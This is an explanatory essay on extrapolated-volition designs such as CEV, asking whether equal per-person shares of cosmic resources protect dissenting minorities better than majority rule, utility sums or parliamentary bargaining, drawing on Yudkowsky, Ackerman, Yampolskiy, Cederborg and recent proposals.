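# Equal per-person resource shares as protection for minorities in extrapolated-volition designs

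## What is an extrapolated-volition design, and how could a minority lose under one?

An extrapolated-volition design is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act on these wants, called their extrapolated volitions, rather than simply follow their present requests. The best-known such design is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, a superintelligence acts on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.

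The agreement may be incomplete. Some people could know everything relevant, think for as long as they liked, and still want a different future from the one most others want. These people are dissenters, and the majority's wishes might override theirs. One suggested safeguard is to guarantee each person an equal share of all resources, possibly including distant galaxies, to use according to their own values. How much dissenters need this guarantee depends on what the design already does for them.

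### From one person to all of humanity

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, explains the idea with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you open the refrigerator and find only lemonade. Your friend would presumably ask for lemonade if they knew this, so you bring lemonade. You have taken your model of how your friend decides, added a fact they didn't have, and acted on the result.

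More arguments can also change a person's wishes. Somebody set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Self-knowledge can have the same effect. A person who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes the motive is pure goodness, might drop the idea after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The process has to exclude some changes of mind, such as those caused by a pattern of rotating spirals that hacked the brain. It therefore has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely move people, using standards the person would endorse.

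The green shoes example is the hopeful case for an unpopular group. If hostility toward the group rests on a mistake or on unexamined spite, extrapolation should remove it before anyone weighs one person's wishes against another's.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the whole species. He described the target as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The last condition requires the AI to model people influencing one another, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would miss the social forces that make people nicer. The target includes only the resulting wishes that converge and do not interfere with each other.

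Yudkowsky called this agreement "coherence." It increases as more people actively agree and as their wishes grow stronger or more settled, and it decreases as more people actively disagree. Muddle weakens a wish, as in his example of someone who would not want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly without one. Spread, his word for unpredictability in what a person would come to want, also weakens a wish. When muddle and spread are too high, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down safely, rather than guessing.

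He also wanted it to take less agreement to block an action than to authorise one. In his example, our far-future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

A small dissenting group would want the rule that favours blocking, but Yudkowsky soon became less committed to it. The published paper includes a note, written two days after the paper itself, in which he calls the paper obsolete. He explained that he had confused two tasks, writing the starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants and describing a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about coherence to the second task. They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they did not make it too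 hard to improve. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, without any sort of political compromise, because a requirement to compromise would be very hard to remove later. This protects humanity from the programmers' early mistakes, but it also means that a dissenter can't count on the rule.

The revised account is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023. The AI does what existing humans would want after extrapolation, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Where their volitions do not cohere, it should not intervene. For example, the AI prevents a machine from killing people by turning all matter into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but it does not interfere with pizza toppings, since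 people would still disagree about them. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, the article suggests choosing a kind they would both like or, failing that, using something like a coin flip to decide who gets their way.

The hard disagreements concern how other people may live, and whether those would survive extrapolation is conjecture, since nobody can run the procedure. Much persecution draws on factual beliefs, such as beliefs about what a god commands, and better information might end it. But people can also object to another group's way of life in itself. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the suggestion that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would disown. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its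 own programme, also declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that every human carries the same implicit moral questions. All sides therefore allow that some people would still dissent after extrapolation, but they disagree about how many would and over what.

### When the majority agrees on something the minority abhors

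The simplest way for a minority to lose is for a large, settled majority to want the wrong thing. Yudkowsky raised this worry about his own proposal in 2004, calling it "tyranny of the extrapolated majority", and worked through the case of infants.

The plan for a six-month-old to become a human adult exists in its genes and its parents' heads, but not in its own wishes. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might therefore turn it into something very strange, a super-infant that never joins the human world. Yudkowsky guessed that 95 percent of extrapolated humanity, himself included, would want infants to keep developing towards ordinary human minds. A few people might care so strongly about individual rights that they would give each infant a private universe and let it develop in its own way, whatever anyone else thought, but they would probably lose under CEV.

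He accepted that result. He allowed that he might turn out to be among the 5 percent whose extrapolated philosophy is pure libertarianism, and so have thrown away the one chance to free humanity, but he judged this better than being dead. He argued that people can sometimes affect one another without consent, and that a world without that possibility might be worse. The infant case makes his argument sound reasonable because most readers will side with the 95 percent. The same arrangement looks different to a reader who expects the majority's settled view to condemn their own marriage or religion.

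### When no agreement exists to protect the minority

A minority can also lose without humanity agreeing to act against it. If the AI acts only on what humanity agrees on, and humanity does not agree that a group deserves protection, the AI may do nothing while others attack that group.

Readers of the 2004 paper argued about this on the forum LessWrong. One critic supposed that 80 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, wanted to kill the other 20 percent. The 20 percent would object, so there would be no consensus either for the killing or for stopping it. An AI that waited for consensus before acting would therefore not intervene.

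A defender of CEV replied that such a wish would almost certainly rest on false beliefs, which extrapolation would correct. If the wish remained after extrapolation, he preferred an AI that stayed out to one that imposed either side's values on the other. Someone else asked why the AI had to solve the problem at all, when societies already have ways of preventing mass murder. The critic answered that those ways have failed many times. He added that a superintelligence would have to keep rival AIs from gaining power, if only to protect its own goals, and that this would stop the minority from building an AI to protect itself. His second point seems stronger. Today a threatened group can arm itself, flee or find allies, and even a superintelligence that stayed out of the conflict could block some of these options.

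Another participant observed that "doing nothing" is never neutral, because it favours either a group that can already defend itself or the powerful enemies of a weak one.

The 2004 rules do not settle whether the AI would protect the minority. They require less agreement to prevent an event than to steer history towards one, which helps a minority asking the AI to prevent a massacre. But strong disagreement counts against coherence, and in the critic's example four-fifths of humanity disagrees strongly. One reader who reread the text concluded that protection might come only as a side effect of other things the AI did. He also suspected that real people, once extrapolated, would agree enough that the case would not arise.

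Changing how much agreement the AI requires before it acts replaces one problem with another. If it requires near-unanimity, a small group that believes death is good for people could keep everyone else mortal. If it requires much less, 99 percent could agree to kill the remaining 1 percent. The programmers have to choose the threshold, at least the first time, because the procedure for extrapolating humanity's volition can't produce an answer without one.

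### When the majority gains by taking the minority's resources

Hatred isn't necessary. A majority could be indifferent to a minority and still want what it has.

The resources at stake could be very large. In 2004 Yudkowsky pictured trillions of lives or more, with stars and galaxies for cities. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Proposals for equal shares assume that a superintelligent system, the allocator, divides this endowment and enforces the division. If the allocator works as intended, nobody can seize another person's share by force, and a minority's prospects depend on the rule that the allocator follows. CEV by itself does not specify any property rules. Yudkowsky's list of changes that might shock people today includes the possibility that humanity would abandon private property.

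The same LessWrong readers disagreed about whether people who knew more and had thought longer would still want to take from others. The defender of CEV argued that a person can use only so much land, energy or money, so killing for more makes no sense once there is enough for everybody. He did not expect extrapolated volitions to be greedy for the sake of greed. The critic replied that a person living inside a simulation could use more computing power to live longer, and might never want to stop. He added that a given volume of space can hold only a limited number of different physical states, so anyone whose wants keep growing without limit must eventually want more space.

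A commenter on the Arbital article argued that growth in total wealth removes the conflict to the extent that people just want happy, normal lives, but that many people also have preferences about the world at large. Satisfying those preferences uses up resources that could have served someone else's. Someone who wants the galaxies full of flourishing minds and someone who wants them left untouched can both live in comfort and still compete for the same stars. Abundance would therefore do much more to keep dissenters out of poverty than to satisfy their preferences about the universe.

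### Can strong preferences protect a few people?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that CEV need not be a majority vote. In 2004 he wrote that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent. The Arbital article keeps this idea and compares it to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party can use its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most.

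The article gives the example of hurting animals. Few people would gain very much from this in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Vegans could get their way without seizing control of the procedure, though they might have to use up some of their negotiating strength. Yudkowsky thinks that is fair, since other people care about other things and the programmers have no reason to favour one person's cause. It looks less fair when the cause is a group's own safety, because a persecuted minority would use up influence on being left alone while everyone else used theirs to get the future they wanted.

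Yudkowsky gives no formula for how strong a preference must be to outweigh a larger group's. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI multiplied the number of people on each side by the average strength of their preference. Ten percent of people would then beat 60 percent if they cared more than six times as much. To beat the other 90 percent, they would have to care more than nine times as much, and a group of 1 percent facing everybody else would have to care more than 99 times as much. The smallest minorities therefore have the least protection under this rule, unless one person can care almost without limit compared with another. But if the rule allowed that, a few fanatics could outweigh everyone else. The AI would also need a way to compare the strength of preferences across different minds, and the result could decide who wins.

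The reply works best against a majority that doesn't care much. Yudkowsky described a case where it fails, which he called the "selfish bastards" problem. In it, 90 percent of humanity, after any reasonable extrapolation, would accept a world where people may create artificial people and hurt them, as long as the 90 percent keep their own rights. The AI's sponsors and builders belong to the other 10 percent and abhor that world. The majority also gets so much out of being "God-Emperors" that its preference outweighs the minority's objection, even in a parliament that accounts for how strongly each side cares.

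Yudkowsky considers why the 10 percent might hand over control anyway and finds each reason inadequate. Fairness to the majority conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. By keeping control, the builders would not betray any supporters, because in this example the 90 percent neither supported nor permitted the project. The builders also could not justify handing over control as deferring to a wiser judgment, because after full reflection they would not consider the verdict wiser. The artificial people would have no say, since CEV extrapolates only the humans who exist when it starts, so they would depend entirely on the dissenters who care about them. Yudkowsky tentatively proposes a staged check that would let the project's contributors reject the outcome.

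The case is hypothetical, and his remark about animals suggests that he does not expect most people to care so much about cruelty. But it shows that weighting preferences by strength does not guarantee a minority's protection. Such weighting can even favor people who want to do harm. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticizes the parliamentary version, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that one form of that version gives outsized power to people who sincerely want to harm others.

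A guarantee for minorities would have to limit what the majority can get, no matter how much the majority wants it. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. That floor would forbid the AI from deceiving a dissenter, even for a benevolent reason, but it would not by itself give the dissenter any land, energy or computing power to live by different values.

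## What would an equal share guarantee, and who has proposed it?

An equal share would give a dissenter resources that no majority could vote away. If R is the total resources and N is the number of claimants (those entitled to a share), each claimant controls R/N, and the allocator carries out that claimant's extrapolated volition within that share.

Suppose 1,000 people have equal claims to 1,000 star systems. After extrapolation, 990 of the people would fill the systems with cities and ten would leave them wild. If the AI followed the larger group everywhere, no wild systems would remain. Under the equal-share rule, the ten people control ten systems and can leave them wild. They don't have to persuade the other 990, and nobody has to compare how strongly the two groups care. In general, if N people share R resources equally, any k of them who pool their shares control kR/N, so 1 percent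 of the claimants control 1 percent of the resources however much the rest dislike their plans.

The guarantee covers means, not results. If the ten wanted all 1,000 systems left wild, they would get 1 percent of what they wanted.

The allocator no longer needs agreement between people, but each person's own wishes must still agree to some extent. Muddle and spread can weaken one person's extrapolated wishes as well as humanity's. If a person's extrapolated wishes point in several directions, the allocator needs a default, such as leaving the share unused until the wishes settle or following the person's present instructions.

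The allocator also has to decide how much people interact with each other while it extrapolates them. It could model people growing up together, as in CEV, and then apply each result only to that person's own share. But a dissenter whose simulated future includes centuries of conversation with the majority may come to agree with it. Whether that happens through honest persuasion or social pressure, an equal share can't protect their dissent if it disappears before the allocator acts on it.

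### What the rule leaves open

R/N is not yet a complete instruction. Before an allocator could follow it, somebody would have to settle at least these points:

- Who counts. Counting only the humans alive at the start, as CEV does, makes N about 8 billion. Adding animals, future people or digital minds (minds that run on a computer and can therefore be copied) makes every share smaller.
- What the allocator measures. Stars, mass, energy and computing power can each give a different division, and a nearby galaxy may be worth more to its owner than an identical one billions of light-years away.
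- When it takes the count. One count at the start fixes the shares for good. Redivision, which means recalculating every share when the number of claimants changes, makes room for newcomers at the expense of everyone already there. R changes too, since the expansion of the universe carries three or four galaxies a year permanently out of reach.
- Which uses it forbids. A ban on torture and slavery is the usual minimum.
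- Who enforces the division, and what stops the enforcer from changing it.

If a majority could choose the answer to the first question, it could exclude a minority from receiving shares and then divide everything equally among everyone else.

### Three forms of the guarantee

The simplest form divides everything. Nothing remains for humanity to decide jointly, except whatever people arrange by pooling their shares.

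In a weaker form, the allocator divides only a fraction g of all resources equally, which guarantees each claimant control of at least gR/N. A joint procedure, such as CEV or a vote, decides how to use the remaining (1 − g)R. If g were one-fifth in the example above, the allocator would divide 200 star systems, and the ten dissenters would control two between them. The other 800 might all become cities. Setting g to 1 gives full division, and setting it to 0 gives CEV with no guarantee.

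The rule does not specify a value for g. A small fraction of a very large total could be plenty for people who mainly want to live well in their own way. But g also limits how much of the universe anyone can be sure of shaping, which matters to people whose values concern the universe at large.

The third form uses equal shares only as a negotiation baseline, the outcome that takes effect if bargaining fails. In that outcome, d, every claimant uses R/N alone. Another plan x, which need not give anyone exactly R/N, replaces d only if every claimant i rates it at least as highly (uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(d)). Suppose the 990 city-builders want their cities close together and the ten hold systems in the middle. The majority might offer them 15 distant systems in exchange. The ten keep what they have unless they accept the deal.

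In this third form, a claimant rates the whole of d, including what everyone else would do with their shares. Someone horrified by what the neighbours would build may rate d very low and therefore accept a poor deal to prevent it.

### How large would a share be?

Most popular calculations of an equal share start from the same figures. *If the stars were given out today*, a short online calculation, takes an estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* and assumes 100 billion stars in each. That makes 2 × 10²¹ stars in total, or 250 billion stars (2.5 galaxies) for each of 8 billion people.

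The calculation divides the stars in proportion to present wealth rather than equally. It uses the bank UBS's estimate that the world's wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so each dollar corresponds to about 4.4 million stars. The table gives the results for four wealth groups, and the last column compares them with an equal share.

| Net worth | Share of population | Average stars per person, divided by wealth | Compared with 250 billion stars |
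|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 3.2 billion | about 1/80 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 74 billion | about 3/10 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 600 billion | 2.4 times |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 7.9 trillion | 32 times |

On these figures, anyone with less than the world average of about $56,000 would get more under equal division. The choice of rule therefore greatly affects how much most people would hold, even though 3.2 billion stars is already more than anyone could use for ordinary comfort.

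The figure of 250 billion stars is much less certain than it looks, mostly because R is uncertain. The number of people matters little, since each would get about 2.2 galaxies with 9 billion claimants and two with 10 billion.

Galaxies differ enormously in size, and the estimate of 20 billion Milky Ways works best as a measure of ordinary matter. Most ordinary matter in the universe is thin gas that has never formed stars, and the Milky Way has turned more of its matter into stars than the universe has on average. Multiplying 20 billion by the number of stars in the Milky Way therefore probably overstates the number of existing stars several-fold. A share might contain some tens of billions of stars and a large amount of gas. Whether the gas is worth having depends on future technology.

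The estimate also assumes that probes leave soon and travel at close to the speed of light, and that nobody else has taken the galaxies they reach. If humanity settled only the Milky Way, each of 8 billion people would get 12.5 stars. *If the stars were given out today* treats the Milky Way and the whole reachable universe as sensible lower and upper bounds, which differ by a factor of 20 billion. Designing a guarantee that works only near the upper bound would be reckless.

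At the upper bound, though, dividing even a tiny fraction of the resources would guarantee each person a lot. If the allocator divided only a millionth of all resources and left the rest to a joint decision, each person would still control about 250,000 stars.

### Ackerman's manna

The case for splitting a new world equally is older than the AI proposals. The American legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman made it in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), with a story about settlers on a spaceship approaching an empty planet. The planet has one resource, manna, which people can divide as finely as they like and turn into any object they want. There isn't enough to satisfy everybody, so the settlers have to decide who gets how much before they land.

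They decide by talking, and any settler who claims some manna must give a reason if another settler challenges the claim. Ackerman's principle of neutrality bars settlers from arguing that their own idea of a good life is better than someone else's, or that they are better people than someone else. This rules out asking for extra manna because worship matters more than sport, or because one's family is nobler. A settler can still say, roughly, that they are at least as good as anyone else and should therefore get at least as much. Since every settler can say this, only equal shares can satisfy all of them.

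This argument is useful to dissenters because nobody's share depends on what they plan to do with it. The majority may think a settler's plans are pointless, but under neutrality that is no reason to give the settler less.

It is less clear that neutrality leads to equal amounts. A settler with a disability might need twice as much manna to live as well as the others, and could ask for it without claiming to be better than anyone. Ackerman starts from equal division but accepts some compensation for people born with disadvantages of this kind.

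Ackerman's scheme has only the division rule in common with extrapolated-volition designs. His settlers use their manna for whatever they actually value, even if they value it by mistake. He also assumes a perfect technology for enforcing whatever distribution turns out to be just. In later proposals, the allocator does this enforcing.

### A simulated world for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposed a similar separation in *Personal Universes* (2019) while considering a different problem, which was how an AI could serve many people whose values conflict. He thought merging those values into one set of goals would be especially hard, so he proposed instead to give each person a simulated universe that fits that person's values.

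The AI then has to satisfy only one person in each world, while protecting the computers that run all the worlds. People who want a strictly religious city and people who want no religion near them no longer compete for the same space.

People given separate worlds would still compete for computing power, because somebody has to decide how much each world gets. Dividing computing power equally per person (R/N) could settle that, but it is an addition to the basic idea of separate worlds.

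Yampolskiy assumed that another method would already have extracted each person's values. If that method also extrapolated those values, his design would come close to the full safeguard, since each person would have a world that followed their extrapolated volition. The design would work best for wishes about one's own life and surroundings. It would do much less for external preferences, which are preferences about what other people have or do. For example, a simulation without animal suffering would not give someone who wants real animals to stop suffering what they want.

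### Dividing sunlight

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 forum post, starts with a future in which spacecraft orbiting the Sun power most of the economy and ordinary people find it hard to earn a living. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. That is about 40 million billion watts, roughly 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today.

Under the post's proposal, anyone may run solar panels that collect less sunlight than their own entitlement. A company that collects more has to rent the extra from other owners, who post their prices in a shared database. A state-like body matches the company with the cheapest unclaimed slice and sends it a bill due in 30 days. Solar panels are hard to hide, so the author expects cheating to be harder than under a land tax.

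Owners would mostly get a basic income, like a much richer version of the dividend that Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. This would keep a dissenter out of poverty, and a commenter's variation would also let people commit their sunlight directly to a project they support, such as terraforming Mars or a colony at Alpha Centauri. But the plan does not address extrapolated volition, and it relies on future law enforcement, perhaps under a single world government, whereas the full safeguard relies on an allocator.

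The author also argues that the scheme makes sense only once sunlight has become scarce. While almost all of the Sun's light goes to waste, charging rent for it would slow down companies whose energy could make everything cheaper.

### The galaxies in *AI 2040*

The most recent proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the AI Futures Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

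An epilogue and a supplement on space governance, which the project files under "Speculative Analysis", discuss who would own the rest of the universe. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who contributed some of the writing, explains that the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that a discussion of which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

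Each person starts with an equal claim worth, in expectation, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies on the usual estimate. People may then exchange their claims for assets on Earth, so the division may not stay equal. According to the epilogue, wealthy people could end up controlling much of space as a result, but those who sold would be poor only by comparison, since everyone would be rich by the standards of 2026. People disagree about whether anyone should be able to sell a share at all.

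An equal share protects a dissenter only if it is a claim to a definite quantity. An equal share in expectation is not enough, because a lottery in which one person in ten billion wins everything also gives each person an expected ten-billionth. That lottery treats people equally beforehand but leaves everyone except the winner with nothing.

The supplement also describes making people wait before they could sell, or releasing a tenth of the resources at once, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium, which would leave time to correct mistakes. The epilogue mentions a plan to reserve 10 percent for people who had behaved altruistically. If the allocator set that tenth aside first and divided the rest equally, each of 8 billion people would get 2.25 galaxies instead of 2.5.

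The paper gives a practical reason for thinking about this before superintelligence exists. If people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they may spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the danger. Promising equal shares in advance would weaken the motive to compete. Tradable claims would weaken it less, because money gathered beforehand could still buy galaxies afterwards.

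Under *AI 2040*, people choose for themselves how to use their claims, and their choices aren't checked against their extrapolated volition. Someone could therefore sell two galaxies because of a false belief that extrapolation would have corrected. So none of these four proposals provides the complete safeguard. Ackerman, the sunlight plan and *AI 2040* each include a version of equal division, and Yampolskiy proposes a world built around each person's values.

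### Who would hold the line?

All of this assumes that the division would last. The forum essay *on owning galaxies* criticizes the belief that shares in AI companies will soon be exchangeable for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about how much superintelligence would change. This is a serious objection to *AI 2040*, where people hold claims and trade them. It has less force against an allocator built to divide the resources itself, which would not need anyone to respect ownership claims. But the division would then depend on who builds the allocator and whether they succeed.

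Distance makes enforcement even harder. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that if one settlement conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. They might then leave it to others to punish the aggressor. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and prevent the attack.

The *AI 2040* supplement suggests a way to do this, and Forethought develops it. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would watch the colony's industry and new AI systems, and let no further probes leave without a copy of itself on board. Otherwise the inhabitants could mostly govern themselves. Forethought doesn't say the galaxies should be divided equally, but a nightwatchman could enforce equal shares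 as easily as unequal ones.

The nightwatchman would also be very hard to remove. A mistake in its rules could last as long as the settlements did, and a fault shared by every copy could make them all fail together. Building the copies differently would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was defective. Its surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site in every star system. Dissenters might reasonably fear such a guard more than they fear their neighbours. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

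## Does an equal share protect a dissenter better than a vote or a negotiation?

Instead of dividing resources equally, a superintelligence could handle conflicting extrapolated volitions by following the majority, adding up everyone's gains and losses, or having everyone's representatives negotiate. All three protect dissenters in some cases but fail in different ways. One form of negotiation could let a tiny group of cruel people take everything.

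### Following the majority

Suppose 51 people out of 100 want to impose something on the other 49. Under majority rule they can, whatever it is and however little they care about it. If each of the 51 would gain 0.1 on some common scale and each of the 49 would lose 5, the vote would still be 51 to 49.

A cleverer voting system wouldn't necessarily help. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, looks at systems that meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires them to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. An option that the same 51 people rank first will beat every rival, so the system must choose it, even if the option is to hurt the 49 as much as possible and the 51 think this would be only slightly nice. Letting people vote for lotteries between outcomes makes no difference, because the 51 would vote for a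 lottery in which their favourite always comes up.

Human governments rarely give a narrow majority this much power. Constitutions restrict what a majority can do, and one that hardly cared about persecuting its neighbours wouldn't risk civil war to do it. An AI strong enough to carry out any decision safely would remove that risk. Cederborg adds that solid majorities might matter more after extrapolation, especially if many people turn out to value having the same values as the majority.

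### Adding up gains and losses

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. A rule that chooses the outcome with the largest total utility would protect those 49 people, because the majority's gains add up to 5.1 and the minority's losses to 245.

Smaller groups do worse. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 from a plan and the other ten would each lose 5. The gains total 90 and the losses 50, so the plan goes ahead. The rule puts no limit on what one person can lose if enough other people gain.

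One published method puts everyone on a common scale by rescaling utilities so that each person's vary by the same amount across all the possible options. Cederborg shows that this could let one very unusual person dictate the outcome, even though it seems to give everyone an equal say. In his example, Bob gives the highest score to a single option and the lowest score to all the others.

A simplified calculation shows why Bob wins. Suppose there are n options, and ordinary people rate half of them close to their best and half close to their worst. If everyone's utilities must have a variance of 1, an ordinary person's best and worst options are about 2 points apart. Bob gives nearly all the options the same score, so the rescaling stretches the gap between his one good option and the rest to about √n points. He can then outvote √n/2 people who all rate his option as the worst. With about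 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, he can outvote 8 billion such people, and a superintelligence choosing between whole futures would have far more options.

Few people, if any, are like Bob, and a designer who knew about the problem could look for another scale. But Cederborg finds the same flaw in two other published methods. An equal share doesn't depend on a scale, since Bob gets R/N however extreme his scores are.

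### Bostrom's parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom designed his parliamentary model for a single person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises before voting. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version in which the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

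The delegates' mistaken belief protects minorities because a group with 51 percent of the votes thinks it has a 49 percent chance of losing, and so has a reason to seek a compromise. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 follow a rule against pork. Curry probably wins because no delegate strongly objects to it, although the largest group favours the pie.

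Yudkowsky proposed using the same procedure for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines a version in which the delegates hold a single vote on what successor AI to build. Separate votes on separate questions could leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

If the delegates can't agree, each votes for their own favourite future and expects one randomly drawn vote to decide everything. Yudkowsky and Cederborg call this negotiation baseline "random dictator". Newberry and Ord avoid the name because delegates who have bargained may vote for a compromise, but the name fits what the delegates expect if bargaining fails.

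The baseline puts the 49 people in a good position. Without a deal, the majority has a 51 percent chance of getting its way, which is worth about 0.05 to each of its members. The 49 could persuade the majority to give way by offering something worth slightly more, such as support on another question. The ten people facing 90 do less well, because with a tenth of the votes they can insist on compensation for only a tenth of their loss. Without a deal, they each expect to lose 4.5, so they would accept the plan, and a certain loss of 5, in exchange for something worth 0.5 to each of them.

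### How 1 percent could take everything

The random-dictator baseline is the source of the outsized power that Yudkowsky conceded in 2023. His note in the Arbital article illustrates the objection, which came from Cederborg, with numbers. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Count an empty future as 0, heaven as +1 and hell as −100. If the negotiation fails, each of the other 99 percent expects heaven with probability 0.99 and hell with probability 0.01:

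0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

An empty future, valued at 0, is slightly better than this, so the 99 percent would hand over all the resources in the universe in return for an agreement not to create hell.

They might even accept harm. If a fraction p of people want a hell that is h times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline is worth (1 − p) − ph to everyone else. With p still at 1 percent and h at 1,000, that is −9.01, so people would accept a guaranteed outcome nine times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a similar bargain, in which a few fanatics want the AI to punish all heretics as much as possible, and the heretics' delegates vote for a lesser but still horrific punishment to avoid any risk of the worst one. A smaller group could still be dangerous, since a superintelligence could presumably always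 think of something worse. If one person in a million wanted a hell about a million times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline would be worth about zero to everyone else, and any worse hell would make it negative.

The same procedure gives much less to less hostile people, so it favours the minority that everyone else needs protection from. If the 1 percent merely wanted everything for themselves and would leave everybody else with nothing, the others' baseline would be 0.99, and they would give up no more than 0.01 to reach an agreement. A dissenter who wishes nobody any harm has even less bargaining power.

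This flaw is easy to miss because the parliament suits its original purpose, which was to weigh the moral theories that one person finds plausible. As Cederborg notes, it would be very surprising if one of those theories called for hurting the others. But among billions of people, some do want to hurt others. In his note, Yudkowsky accepted that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

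The figures of 1 percent and 100 are only illustrations, and nobody knows how many people would still want hell for others after extrapolation. But removing the random element would bring back the problem with majority rule, because a solid majority of 51 percent would know it would win and have no reason to bargain.

### Bargaining from equal shares

An equal-share baseline guarantees the 1 percent control of a small part of the resources, rather than a small chance of controlling everything. Let v be the value to someone of living in their own share by their own values. If a share is enough for nearly everything they want, v may be close to 1. If value rises in proportion to resources, v may be tiny, but it is still above zero. Because people can refuse any offer worth less than v to them, they don't have to give up everything to escape hell.

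This works only if no owner can invade another owner's share, take people out of it, or get the allocator to do either. Otherwise the baseline again includes hell, and the 1 percent can make the same threat as before. The threat could also return if the 1 percent created new victims inside their own shares and their neighbours cared enough about those victims.

Even an exception that looks sensible could break this condition. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia based on their extrapolated volition. In the discussion that followed, Roko suggested settling disputes about what people do inside their utopias by letting anyone stop someone else's computation if they surrendered as many resources as it would use. The system would then destroy both amounts.

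Cederborg replied that people with modest needs could use this to kill their neighbours. If everyone had an equal share, ten people could give up nine of their shares to destroy the shares of nine people they disliked, and live on the one that remained. A 55 percent majority could destroy everything the other 45 percent owned and still have 10 percent of all resources, and at cosmic scale, losing the rest would hardly deter them.

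Work on moral uncertainty also considers giving the parties resources before they bargain. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines an approach in which agents representing moral theories receive a person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks each theory is. The agent for a theory the person considers 10 percent likely would start with a tenth of the money. One commenter objected that a theory of how to decide should derive this division rather than assume it. The same objection applies to an equal-share baseline. Bargaining can't justify the shares it starts from, so equality needs a separate argument, such as Ackerman's argument that no claimant can give a neutral reason for getting more.

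The table shows the results of the four rules for groups of 100 people. In the last column, one person wants to put the other 99 in a hell that would make each of them worse off by 100.

| Rule | 51 gain 0.1 each, 49 lose 5 each | 90 gain 1 each, ten lose 5 each | One person wants hell for 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Largest total utility | Blocked | Goes ahead | Blocked, unless that person gains more than 9,900 |
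| Parliament with random dictator | Majority backs down for a small concession | Probably goes ahead, with a little compensation | That person can demand everything |
| Equal shares that nobody else can reach into | The 49 keep control of their shares | The ten keep control of theirs | The 99 keep control of theirs |

Protecting the ten people in the middle column can block a plan that would produce a net gain of 40. If the plan needs everyone's resources, the other 90 people have to give it up or compensate the ten for agreeing. Their total gain of 90 would be enough to cover the ten's total loss of 50.

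### Why a right is safer than a veto

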